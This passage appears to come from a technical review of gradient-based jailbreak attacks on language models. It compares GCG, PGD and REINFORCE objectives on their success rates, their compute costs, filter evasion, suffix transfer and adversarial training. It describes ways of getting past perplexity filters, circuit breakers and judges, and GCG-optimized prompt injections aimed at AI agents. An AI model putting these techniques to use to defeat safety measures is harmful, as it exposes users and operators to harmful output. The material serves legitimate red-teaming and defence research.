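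Optimizing for judged harm instead of a fixed reply multiplied the computation per step by 9.4 for GCG and 33.3 for PGD, averaged over tests on Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3 8B. An ordinary PGD step takes three passes through the model, while generating a 128-token reply takes 128 sequential passes. PGD uses the replies for only a single update, whereas GCG uses them to compare hundreds of candidates.

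On an H100, a GCG step on Llama 3 with the new objective takes about 2.6 seconds if the replies are short and harmless, and up to 13.2 seconds if they are long and harmful. Of those 13.2 seconds, generating the replies takes 3.4 and testing the candidates takes 8.9, so most of GCG's extra time is spent testing candidates on longer texts.

The new objective reduces PGD's speed advantage over GCG per step by a factor of about 3.5. By the earlier rough estimate, PGD's 5,000 steps would take about a tenth of the time of GCG's 500. With the new multipliers, they would take nearly 40 percent of that time.

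Both attacks can still be worth the extra time. When Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for up to 5,000 steps on Llama 3, the two REINFORCE attacks had higher success rates at most of the run times compared. But that comparison used the same judges that the REINFORCE attacks optimize for, which favors those attacks.

### GCG gains more than PGD

On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, the new objective raised every success rate. The changes are relative to the affirmative objective:

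| Model | REINFORCE-GCG | Change in points | REINFORCE-PGD | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 88% | +31 | 82% | +26 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 87% | +24 | 84% | +30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | +24 | 22% | +5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | +38 | 69% | +12 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 95% | +9 | 94% | +7 |

The two attacks had almost the same average with the affirmative objective, but with the judged-harm objective GCG averages 80 percent and PGD 70. On Llama 3, GCG rose from 35 to 73 percent and PGD from 57 to 69, so PGD's clear lead became a four-point lead for GCG, which is less than one standard error. On Llama 2, GCG rose from 32 to 56 percent and PGD only from 17 to 22, leaving a 34-point gap that is far too large to be chance.

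One possible reason is that the two attacks used different judges. GCG optimized against the Llama 2 13B judge that also produced the final scores, while PGD used a smaller Mistral 7B judge to save memory. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the Mistral judge classified 96 percent of PGD's 128-token replies as harmful, but the final judge classified only 70 percent of them as harmful. PGD was therefore partly optimizing for replies that only its own judge classified as harmful. This doesn't explain the result on Llama 2, where PGD reached only 26 percent even when scored by the Mistral judge.

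GCG's candidate testing is a more likely explanation. In the earlier experiment with random swaps, the rule for choosing candidates mattered more than the gradient. At each step, GCG scores 512 real prompts with the new objective, while PGD scores only one and otherwise relies on a noisy gradient. PGD may also have found too few harmful replies to learn from on Llama 2, which refuses most persistently. Geisler and colleagues tested neither explanation.

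They did test which replies GCG needs on Llama 3:

| Replies in the objective | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Opening only (affirmative objective) | 35% |
| Opening and random reply | 36% |
| The same, with the opening extended to 128 tokens | 34% |
| The same, plus the harmful reply | 56% |
| The same, plus the greedy reply | 73% |

The middle three rows appear to come from a subset of 50 requests, so each has a standard error of about seven points. Including the random reply made no measurable difference, although it is the only reply sampled from the model's distribution, as the derivation assumes. The gains came from storing a harmful reply once the search found one and from including the greedy reply.

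### The circuit-breaker result

Circuit breaking trains a model to produce incoherent text when it would otherwise produce harmful content. Against Llama 3 8B with this defense, GCG succeeded on 2 percent of requests with the affirmative objective and 23 percent with REINFORCE.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 50 percent. For that result, Geisler and colleagues used harmful replies from the undefended Llama 3 as seeds and counted only the requests for which they had such a reply. If those were the 73 percent of requests on which REINFORCE-GCG had already succeeded, and the attack failed on all the others, the rate for the full set would be about 36 percent.

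In another reported result, without this restriction, REINFORCE-GCG seeded with AdvPrefix openings succeeded on 48 percent of requests to the defended model, compared with 14 percent for AdvPrefix openings with the ordinary loss. The new objective therefore helped a great deal against this defense.

On the undefended Llama 3, REINFORCE added much less to a good opening. GCG reached 70 percent with AdvPrefix and the ordinary loss, 73 percent with REINFORCE and the standard opening, and 81 percent with both. Finding the openings took about five minutes per request on two H100s. At 9.4 times the ordinary running time, 500 steps of REINFORCE-GCG would take over an hour and a half on one H100. A better opening therefore takes less compute, and it would suit PGD particularly well because PGD's steps would stay fast. Geisler and colleagues tried AdvPrefix only with GCG.

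### Can the measured gains be trusted?

An attack that optimizes a judge's score may find replies that fool the judge. REINFORCE-GCG is especially open to this objection, since the same judge guided and graded it. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen replies, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides some evidence for the objection. It reports how a second judge, JailJudge, scored replies from Llama 3.1 8B that a first judge had flagged as harmful. JailJudge gave a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one 64 percent of the time for ordinary GCG, but only 48 percent of the time for REINFORCE-GCG, slightly worse than guessing.

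Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reran both versions of GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and graded them with StrongREJECT, a judge that had played no part in the search. They measured success with one reply per request and with 50, where a single harmful reply among the 50 was enough:

| Model | GCG, 1 reply | REINFORCE-GCG, 1 reply | GCG, 50 replies | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 replies |
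|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 37% | 65% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6% | 12% | 37% | 54% |

The last model has extra training to return to refusing after it starts to comply. REINFORCE still did better on every model, but by much smaller margins, and its advantage against circuit breakers almost disappeared. The judge could have caused these changes, but so could other differences in the experiments, since Beyer and colleagues ran 250 steps instead of 500 and mostly attacked other models.

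Beyer and colleagues also found that both versions of GCG made refusals rarer during the search, but on most models the replies that did comply became no more harmful. This is expected with the affirmative objective, but REINFORCE should have favored the more harmful replies. The pattern remained when the attack itself used StrongREJECT as its judge, so a mismatch between judges doesn't explain it, and Beyer and colleagues have no other explanation.

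Geisler and colleagues graded only the greedy reply, but a prompt with a harmful greedy reply can still produce harmless replies when sampled, and vice versa. Once their GCG attack finds a prompt with a harmful greedy reply, it accepts only changes that keep that reply harmful, so some of the jump from 56 to 73 percent in the ablation may come from a closer match between the attack and the test. The table from Beyer and colleagues shows how much grading a single reply can miss. Sampling fifty replies of 256 tokens raised measured success far more than the change of objective did, and takes about half as much computation as one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B.

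Geisler and colleagues also ran each attack only once per request. The 38-point gain on Llama 3 is too large for this to matter much, but another run could easily reverse GCG's four-point lead on the same model. PGD's five-point gain on Llama 2 is just as uncertain.

### Gradients through the judge, and objectives without one

REINFORCE uses only the judge's score. Earlier, *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) also used a judge's gradient. It used the Gumbel-softmax to represent both the prompt and the reply as mixtures of tokens, and passed the soft reply to a safety classifier so that backpropagation could run from the classifier's score through the reply to the prompt. This takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to pass through every step of generating the reply. The search used 6 prompt tokens and 4 reply tokens, while REINFORCE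 uses replies of up to 128 tokens.

The relaxation gap can now arise in the reply as well as the prompt, and the gradient can steer the search toward text that the classifier misjudges. Wichers and colleagues found that 71 percent of their prompts were distinct and produced an unsafe reply, as judged by the classifier used in the search. The figure fell to 33 percent with a larger, independent classifier, and to 12 percent when that classifier saw only the reply. The search had often produced an offensive prompt that made a harmless reply look unsafe. When they hid the prompt from the classifier during the search, the independent classifier's reply-only figure rose to 57 percent. It reached 62 percent when they instead added a penalty for unnatural prompts.

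*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first adjusts a continuous version of the model's current reply until a safety classifier rates it unsafe, then adjusts the suffix to move the model's output toward the adjusted reply. The target stays close to something the model already says, and the gradient never has to pass through the classifier and the target model together. The paper reports 96 percent success on Llama 3 after 100 iterations. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) also replaces the fixed opening with targets that change during the search, on the grounds that a safety-trained model gives the standard opening very little probability.

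Other objectives need neither a judge nor a target reply during the search, so they would avoid the overhead that hurts PGD most. Beyer and colleagues maximize the entropy of the reply's first token, which makes the word that usually begins a refusal less dominant. After only five GCG steps on Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 50 sampled replies was harmful for 64 percent of requests, compared with 46 percent for the affirmative objective. After 250 steps, the rates were 84 and 79 percent. With a single reply, the affirmative objective did better, at 37 percent compared with 29 percent.

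Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, target the activations that control refusal. Earlier research had found a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and largely controls refusal. Their loss is the squared size of the activations along that direction. Reducing it across all layers and positions worked better than reducing it at a single point. This objective is also a proxy, since a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

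Cakar and colleagues separately revived the Gumbel-softmax relaxation with the usual fixed reply and a gradually falling temperature. They report that it ran 33 times faster than GCG and succeeded more often. Larger models resisted both of their methods with the computation available to the researchers.

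## From token sequences to text that works elsewhere

GCG and PGD both produce tokens, but an attacker normally has to send them as text, which the service's tokenizer converts back into tokens. A suffix is useful outside the optimizer only if it still works after this conversion. It may also have to get past a filter for unnatural text, or work on requests and models not used in the search.

### Sequences that no text can produce

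The tokenizer may split a suffix's text into different tokens from those the search chose. For example, if the search chooses "note" followed by "book", the tokenizer may turn the text into the single token "notebook".

Tokens can also merge across the border between the request and the suffix. Suppose the request ends in "sun", the suffix begins with "flower", and the vocabulary contains "sunflower". The model then receives the single token "sunflower", so the request's tokens change too. Converting only the suffix to text and back would not reveal this, because "flower" by itself comes back unchanged. The same problem can arise where the end of the suffix meets the template markers.

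GCG discards every candidate that changes when converted to text and back, unless all of them change. PGD has only one prompt to test per step, so Geisler and colleagues re-encode that prompt and measure the loss of the result. In the first example, they would measure the loss with "notebook", but the relaxed weights would stay on two separate tokens. The next gradient would not reflect the merge, which can widen the relaxation gap.

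Earlier programs, including HarmBench's, check the suffix in isolation. *AdversariaLLM* checks it by tokenizing the whole conversation at once, including the template. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this check rejected 56.4 percent of candidates, compared with 54.7 percent for an existing implementation. The difference affected 94 percent of the runs. About one in 27 candidates that passed the older check was unreachable, and in some cases the share was as high as 15 percent.

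The toolbox also corrects other tokenization errors, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers. Together, the corrections raised GCG's success rate by "up to 28%" on some models, and the new filter accounts for only part of that gain. It is unclear whether the figure means percent or percentage points. If the starting rate were 40%, it would rise to 51% in the first case and 68% in the second. These measurements are for GCG, but the whole conversation must be re-encoded for PGD too, since re-encoding only the suffix would miss "sunflower".

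Some text also changes before it reaches the model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to hide instructions in documents that an AI agent reads. They allowed only printable ASCII characters so that the string would stay intact in the JSON and YAML data formats. Geisler and colleagues also barred non-ASCII tokens in both PGD and GCG.

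### Perplexity filters

Optimized suffixes are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A common test is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 and the perplexity is its cube root, 4. The text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be 10,000.

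In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter that needs no neural network. It uses a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, based on how often each pair occurs in a trillion tokens of text. If "good" occurs 1,000 times and "morning" follows it 200 times, the probability is 0.2. The model adds one to every count so that unseen pairs do not have zero probability.

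The filter computes the perplexity of every window of eight tokens, which contains seven adjacent pairs, and rejects a prompt if any window reaches 38,276. At this threshold, 99.9 percent of ordinary text passes. Suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of 0.001 and unseen pairs have a probability of one in a billion. A window with one unseen pair then has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes. A window with two has a perplexity of about 52,000, so the filter rejects the prompt.

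This filter reduced ordinary GCG's success rate to almost zero. Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attack to choose only swaps that pass the filter. On 300 HarmBench requests and ten models, the adapted version averaged a 24 percent success rate, compared with 28 percent for ordinary GCG without a filter. The largest drop was on Llama 2 7B, from 36 to 24 percent. The success rate of PRS, a random search that adds a handwritten template, fell from 89 to 82 percent. Three attacks designed to produce more readable prompts averaged only 10 to 19 percent under the filter. The filter is therefore much less effective against attackers who know about it.

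A stricter threshold helps more but also blocks more legitimate users. When the filter let only 95 percent of ordinary text through, PRS struggled to exceed 25 percent on Llama 2 7B. Even the lenient filter works poorly in some languages. It rejected 0.3 percent of HarmBench's requests in English, but 29 percent in German and 69 percent in Finnish.

Boreiko and colleagues also tried filters based on Llama 2's own perplexity. The adapted PRS succeeded 62 percent of the time against these, the same rate as against the bigram filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. An attacker with limited computation might fail and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

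### Fluency in a relaxed attack

None of the five attacks in that study uses relaxed tokens. A relaxed attack can include readability in its loss, because perplexity has a gradient too:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \tilde{X}_{ij}\,\big(-\log p_i(j)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{X}_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at position $i$, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to token $j$ given the earlier positions. If every position holds a single token, the added term is $\lambda$ times the log-perplexity of the suffix. A larger $\lambda$ favors readable text over a low attack loss.

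Suppose one position has a weight of 0.8 on a plausible token with a probability of 0.1, and 0.2 on an implausible one with a probability of 0.00001. This position contributes 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 11.5 = 4.1 to the inner sum. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the implausible token to the plausible one lowers this to 3.2. But the language model computes these probabilities from mixtures at the earlier positions, so the fluency term also has a relaxation gap. A suffix can look fluent as a mixture but become gibberish when the attack picks one token per position.

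Guo and colleagues used a fluency term of this kind in GBDA, against text classifiers. Wichers and colleagues also applied a penalty for unnatural prompts to relaxed tokens, but they searched over only six prompt tokens. For PGD, the idea remains a suggestion by Geisler and colleagues, who mention that the loss could reward low perplexity but did not test this. Biswas and colleagues leave perplexity filters to future work.

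GCG's small loss under the bigram filter may not carry over to PGD. GCG changes one token at a time and can reject any swap that creates a rare pair. PGD may change several tokens in one step, and the resulting pairs depend on all the changes together.

### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix works on many requests. To find one, the attack minimizes the average loss over a set of training requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes this as standard but computationally intensive. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a GCG run took 1.5 hours for one task and 21.9 hours for 18 training tasks.

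Biswas and colleagues' universal suffixes, described earlier, also worked on Mistral and MPT, with success rates of 52 and 30 percent, compared with 60 and 45.5 percent for separate suffixes. But they tested each suffix on the same 50 requests they had used to optimize it, so the results do not show that it would work on new ones. *SlotGCG* (2026) provides a better test, using a variant of GCG that also chooses where in the prompt to insert its tokens. After 500 steps of optimization on 50 requests to Vicuna 7B, the tokens worked on most of 388 other requests.

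A suffix optimized for a single request may also work on others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests, on four models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between requests explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success.

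The direction in a model's activations that controls refusal was a better guide. If $v$ is this direction, and $a$ and $a'$ are the activations without and with the suffix, Ball and colleagues define the suffix's push as

$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

A suffix's push is the amount by which it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction, so a drop from 6 to 2 is a push of 4. Suffixes with a stronger push transferred better, and requests with lower initial scores were easier to jailbreak. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction also mattered, but less, and their effect varied between models.

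A low loss may be a poor guide to transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 GCG suffixes from five models on requests they were not optimized for. Suffixes that would normally count as failures, with a final loss of at least 1.5, succeeded 71 percent of the time. The most successful one had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93 percent of requests. Driving the loss close to zero may overfit a suffix to one request, though 15 suffixes are too few to establish a general rule.

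### From one model to another

Transfer to other models matters most to an attacker who lacks the target's weights. In their 2024 paper on PGD, Geisler and colleagues tested no deployed assistant, and their 2025 experiments also used only open models. The closest evidence for relaxed attacks comes from Biswas and colleagues, who optimized suffixes with EGD on Llama 2 or Vicuna and tried them unchanged on other models. The first column shows EGD's success when it attacked each model directly:

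| Target | Direct attack | Suffixes from Llama 2 | Suffixes from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.5% | – | 16.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 31.5% | 23.0% | – |
| Falcon 7B | 50.5% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| MPT 7B | 45.5% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 21.0% | 20.0% |

Biswas and colleagues do not report how often the models comply without any suffix, so some of these successes may not be due to transfer. The result for Llama 2 is especially surprising because suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on 16.5 percent of requests, more than the 13.5 percent that GCG achieved in the same test by attacking Llama 2 directly. Biswas and colleagues saw only limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

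Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran a similar test with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4 as the judge. Each row shows the model on which they optimized the suffixes, and each column the model they attacked:

| Source | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
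| Mistral 7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, unlike in the EGD test. EGD's suffixes may transfer better, but the difference could also arise because the two tests used different requests and judges. Mistral complied with at least a third of requests whichever model the suffixes came from, which suggests it is easy to jailbreak.

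Attack success also depends on where the tokens are placed. Eddoubi and colleagues tried the same tokens both before and after the request, and counted a success if either version worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of suffixes taken from other models from 15–25 percent to 52–73 percent. A transfer test that uses only one placement can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

Suffixes from Llama 2 were among the most successful on every other model. Ball and colleagues likewise found that suffixes transfer better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, than in the opposite direction. An attacker might therefore do better by optimizing against a model with strong safety training. But according to *Breadth Beats Depth*, results on the source model may not predict success on a target with a very different architecture or training.

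Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections transferred much better within a model family than across families. They took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models. Universal strings succeeded in 47.5 percent of trials on Qwen3-4B itself, 36.0 percent on Qwen3-32B and 29.6 percent on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The rate was 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2 percent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

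Poor transfer only partly explains these low rates, because GPT-5 also resisted most injections optimized against it directly. TAP, which could query GPT-5 and revise its prompts in response, succeeded in less than 5 percent of trials on that model, compared with about 45 percent on Qwen3-4B.

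## What cheaper attacks change in red-teaming

Suppose a developer wants to attack a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters with each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Geisler and colleagues timed GCG's steps on an H100, and their 2024 comparison gives PGD's speed on an A100. The bill comes to:

| Attack | GPU | Time per request | GPU-hours for 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5,000 steps | A100 | 3 min | 10 |
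| GCG, 500 steps | H100 | 11 min | 36 |
| REINFORCE-GCG, short harmless replies | H100 | 22 min | 72 |
| REINFORCE-GCG, long harmful replies | H100 | 110 min | 367 |

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the GPUs and the target models differ. In the 2024 comparison, a GCG step with only 256 candidates took about 3.3 seconds on the A100, the slower GPU, so 500 steps for each of 200 requests would take roughly 93 hours. PGD is therefore about nine times faster than GCG on the same GPU, while the figures in the table give a factor of less than four. If PGD optimizes for judged harm, each step takes 33 times as long, and the total time on the A100 rises to about 330 hours.

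At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the PGD and GCG runs in the first two rows cost about $30 and $110. A developer who tests one model once would hardly notice the difference. Testing 100 versions of a model during training would cost about $3,000 with PGD, $11,000 with GCG, and, in the worst case, $110,000 with REINFORCE-GCG.

### What the bill counts

PGD averages three minutes per request because 25 requests share a run of about 74 minutes. A request run alone loses that saving. GCG took about 0.1 seconds to compute one gradient on the H100, and PGD needs 5,000 gradients of the same kind. Those would take about 500 seconds, not counting the time to test discrete prompts, compared with 650 seconds for a complete GCG run.

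The size of PGD's advantage therefore depends on what one counts:

| Measure, per request | GCG | PGD | GCG ÷ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, backward pass counted as one | 257,000 | 15,000 | 17 |
| Passes, backward pass counted as two | 257,500 | 20,000 | 13 |
| A100 time, PGD attacking 25 requests at once | 28 min | 3 min | 9 |
| H100 time, one request alone | 11 min | at least 8 min | at most 1.3 |

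Counting a backward pass as equal to one forward pass is more accurate for an attack, because an attack needs no gradients for the weights. *Claudini* nevertheless counts it as two, as is usual for training, and so do Beyer and colleagues in their sampling experiments.

Memory determines how many requests can share a PGD run, even though it does not appear on the bill. A larger model leaves less room for prompts on the same GPU, which moves PGD toward the last row of the table unless the developer adds GPUs. GCG can also run out of memory, but it can split its 512 candidates into smaller batches and still keep the GPU fairly busy.

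Queries matter most to someone attacking a hosted service, whose operator can count and limit them. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* defines a query as one forward pass and records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for every attack. It also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample replies to it. GCG uses nearly all its compute to find the prompt, while Best-of-N uses nearly all of it to sample replies. A single total would hide this difference, which matters because an attacker can find a prompt once and then use it many times.

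### Fewer search steps and more replies

The usual test of GCG generates one reply per request after the attack finishes, and generating that reply takes less than 0.01 percent of the attack's computation. Suppose a suffix makes the model give a harmful reply 2 percent of the time. A single reply would almost always be harmless, so the attack would look like a failure. The chance of at least one harmful reply is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64 percent, with 50 replies and 98 percent with 200.

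Beyer and colleagues measured how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between searching and sampling. They ran five attacks on four models, stored the prompt from every step, and sampled many replies to each prompt, so they could calculate afterwards what any division would have achieved. By their count, one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, and one REINFORCE-GCG step takes as much as generating 392. A full GCG run of 500 steps therefore uses enough computation to generate 46,000 replies.

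The most efficient way to match the harm caused by the standard attack was to sample 100 to 200 replies per request and run far fewer search steps, which reduced computation by a factor of up to 100. With the same amount of computation as the standard attack, sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling all the replies at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

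An attacker can even skip the search. When Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B harmful requests without any suffix and sampled 1,000 replies to each, they got at least one harmful reply for 65 percent of the requests. Sampling 1,000 replies takes about as much computation as 11 GCG steps. The search still helps in GCG, whose prompts improved from step to step. Prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, improved less consistently, and those from the other attacks in the experiment hardly improved. Much of the apparent optimization in those attacks may be repeated attempts.

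Beyer and colleagues did not test PGD on relaxed tokens. By the pass counts above, a PGD step takes somewhat less computation than one reply, so 5,000 steps take about as much as 3,600 replies. Stopping the search early would save much less computation than it does with GCG. Ten GCG steps and 200 replies would take about as much computation as 1,100 replies, less than a third of a full PGD run, so a faster optimizer is less useful if a short search is enough.

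FLOPs understate the time sampling takes, because a model has to write a reply one token after another. Beyer and colleagues point out that an attacker has to generate many replies in parallel to get a similar saving in time. The judge also has to read every reply, and each one adds a chance of error. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, it will report a false success for 39 percent of requests when each has 50 harmless replies. A tester who samples more replies therefore needs a judge that wrongly flags replies less often.

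### Predicting the result of a full attack

A developer who only needs to know which of several models is most robust may not need an attack at all. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a collection of human-written jailbreaks, on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. Together the attacks produced 727 prompts per request, and one harmful reply to any of them counted as a success. The evaluation took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, or about 4,800 GPU-hours for all 33 models.

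They then tried to predict the results with three much faster tests:

- Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged and takes about one second per request.
- Prefilling writes a compliant opening into the model's reply and also takes about one second.
- An embedding-space attack, which never has to return to real tokens, takes about five seconds.

For 200 requests, the six attacks would take 96 hours, the embedding attack 17 minutes and direct prompting a little over 3 minutes.

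Direct prompting was the best of the three tests at ranking models from different families, even though it got a harmful reply to fewer than 5 percent of requests on most models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with that of the six attacks, where 1 means an identical order. The other two tests reached 0.79 and 0.90. Direct prompting's Kendall correlation was 0.83, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on which of two models was more robust in about 92 percent of pairs.

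A developer can't tell from a ranking how often the full attacks would succeed. Two robust models can both score zero under direct prompting and still differ widely under attack. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, the linear correlation between direct prompting and the six attacks was only 0.62. Embedding attacks and prefilling correlate more strongly because they succeed more often, which leaves more room for differences between models. The highest linear correlation Beyer and colleagues emphasize is 0.87, evidently for embedding attacks.

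Direct prompting also needs enough requests to catch rare failures. If a model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests, there is a 61 percent chance that it complies with none in a test of 50, and a 5 percent chance in a test of 300. In line with this, direct prompting ranked models best with 50 or more requests, while embedding attacks ranked them best with fewer. Direct prompting will probably need more requests as models become more robust.

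All three tests also roughly tracked the success of the full attacks across different versions of one model, Llama 3 8B, which Beyer and colleagues trained with circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps. A developer could use direct prompting to pick a few promising versions and run GCG or PGD only on those.

None of the six attacks uses relaxed tokens, so the correlations may not hold for PGD. PGD's and GCG's HarmBench results on Llama 2 and Llama 3 differed so much that no single score could have predicted both. The models also had fewer than about 15 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. A developer could improve a model's direct-prompting score by training it specifically to refuse the test requests, without making it any harder to jailbreak.

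### Training needs fresh attacks

Direct prompting can quickly show that a model is weak, but it gives the developer no new prompts for adversarial training. Old adversarial prompts become less useful as the model changes, so each training update uses an attack to search for inputs that break the current version and trains the model to resist them.

Suppose training takes 1,000 updates with 16 attacks each, or 16,000 attacks. At the speeds above, full GCG runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours and full PGD runs about 790. Embedding attacks at five seconds each would take 22 GPU-hours.

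Mazeika and colleagues made training with GCG computationally feasible in R2D2 by keeping a pool of suffixes. Each update took a few suffixes from the pool and continued the search on them for a few more steps, instead of running a full attack from scratch. The model was therefore always trained against suffixes that had recently been adapted to it.

Later work moved to continuous attacks. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xhonneux and colleagues that trains on embedding-space attacks, and they included several models trained this way in their comparison. Such attacks suit training because they don't need to be typeable text, so the search can skip converting the result back to real tokens.

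Relaxed tokens could still have an advantage over free embeddings because these mixtures stay closer to real tokens. A model may lose some of its usefulness by learning to resist embeddings that are far from anything a user could enter. PGD could also use a pool of stored prompts, as R2D2 does. Five more PGD steps on a stored prompt take 15 passes, about as many as a complete embedding attack, while five GCG steps take 2,570.

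Geisler and colleagues named adversarial training as one of the main reasons to want an attack that needs less compute, and hoped that developers would use PGD for it. They did not try this in 2024, and in their 2025 paper they attacked only finished models. The adversarially trained models that Beyer and colleagues collected were trained with GCG, embedding attacks or attacks on the model's internal activations. PGD's benefit for training therefore remains unproven, although the pass counts make it plausible.

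Running a low-compute attack inside the training loop still mainly protects a model against attacks of the same kind. R2D2, for example, withstood GCG but not TAP's prompts in ordinary language. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke three other defenses, which train on examples of known attacks, by adapting their attacks to the defense. They argue that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks does not learn to resist new ones. In image classification, only training that optimizes attacks inside the loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

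### Gradient attacks beside other methods

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them. The group used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks estimate useful changes in embedding space and convert them to tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attack prompts, using the target's behavior as the reward.
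- Search keeps a set of prompts and has a language model rewrite the best ones.
- Human testers, more than 500 of them in an online competition, wrote their own prompts.

They consider current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three, which work directly on text. They think the gradient is a poor guide because small changes in wording can abruptly alter a model's behavior. They also describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and dependent on careful tuning. In image classification, by contrast, simple gradient attacks such as PGD break most defenses better than any person could.

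Gradient attacks sometimes did almost as well as reinforcement learning. Against a defense that adds an optimized protective prompt, a gradient attack succeeded on 96 percent of requests and reinforcement learning on 98 percent. But against circuit breakers, reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench request, while REINFORCE-GCG had succeeded on 23 percent. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on computation, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more efficient. It does suggest that a developer who makes GCG ten times faster could still miss most of a model's weaknesses.

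On a selected set of defenses and tasks, human testers as a group succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The group had hundreds of people, so an individual tester would do worse.

People also have to check the results. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled too. At an assumed one minute per reply, checking one reply for each of 200 requests takes over three hours, and checking 50 replies for each takes 167 hours, far longer than the 10 GPU-hours PGD needs to find the prompts. A developer can shorten this by checking only the replies that a judge has flagged, but then depends on the judge to flag every successful attack.

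Nasr and colleagues also reject the idea that an expensive attack makes a defense secure. They consider a defense broken if a group of GPUs can break it in a day, because a determined attacker can afford that. By this standard, the same defenses deserve trust whether a developer tests them with GCG or PGD, but with PGD the developer finds out sooner and can try more requests and more versions of the attack for the same money.

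### The price of agent-designed attacks

Experts have mostly done the work of adapting an attack to each defense. *Claudini* used AI agents instead, on ordinary subscriptions that cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, which ran Kimi and GLM. Each agent had five A100 GPUs for its experiments.

The run with GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens and took about 19 minutes per experiment. At that rate, 100 experiments take 32 hours, or at most 158 GPU-hours on the five GPUs. At the assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computation costs up to about $475, plus the $100 subscription. That is more than four times the cost of running GCG on 200 requests, but the developer pays it once and can then use the attack on many requests and models. The estimate leaves out the final tests, which *Claudini* ran on other GPUs.

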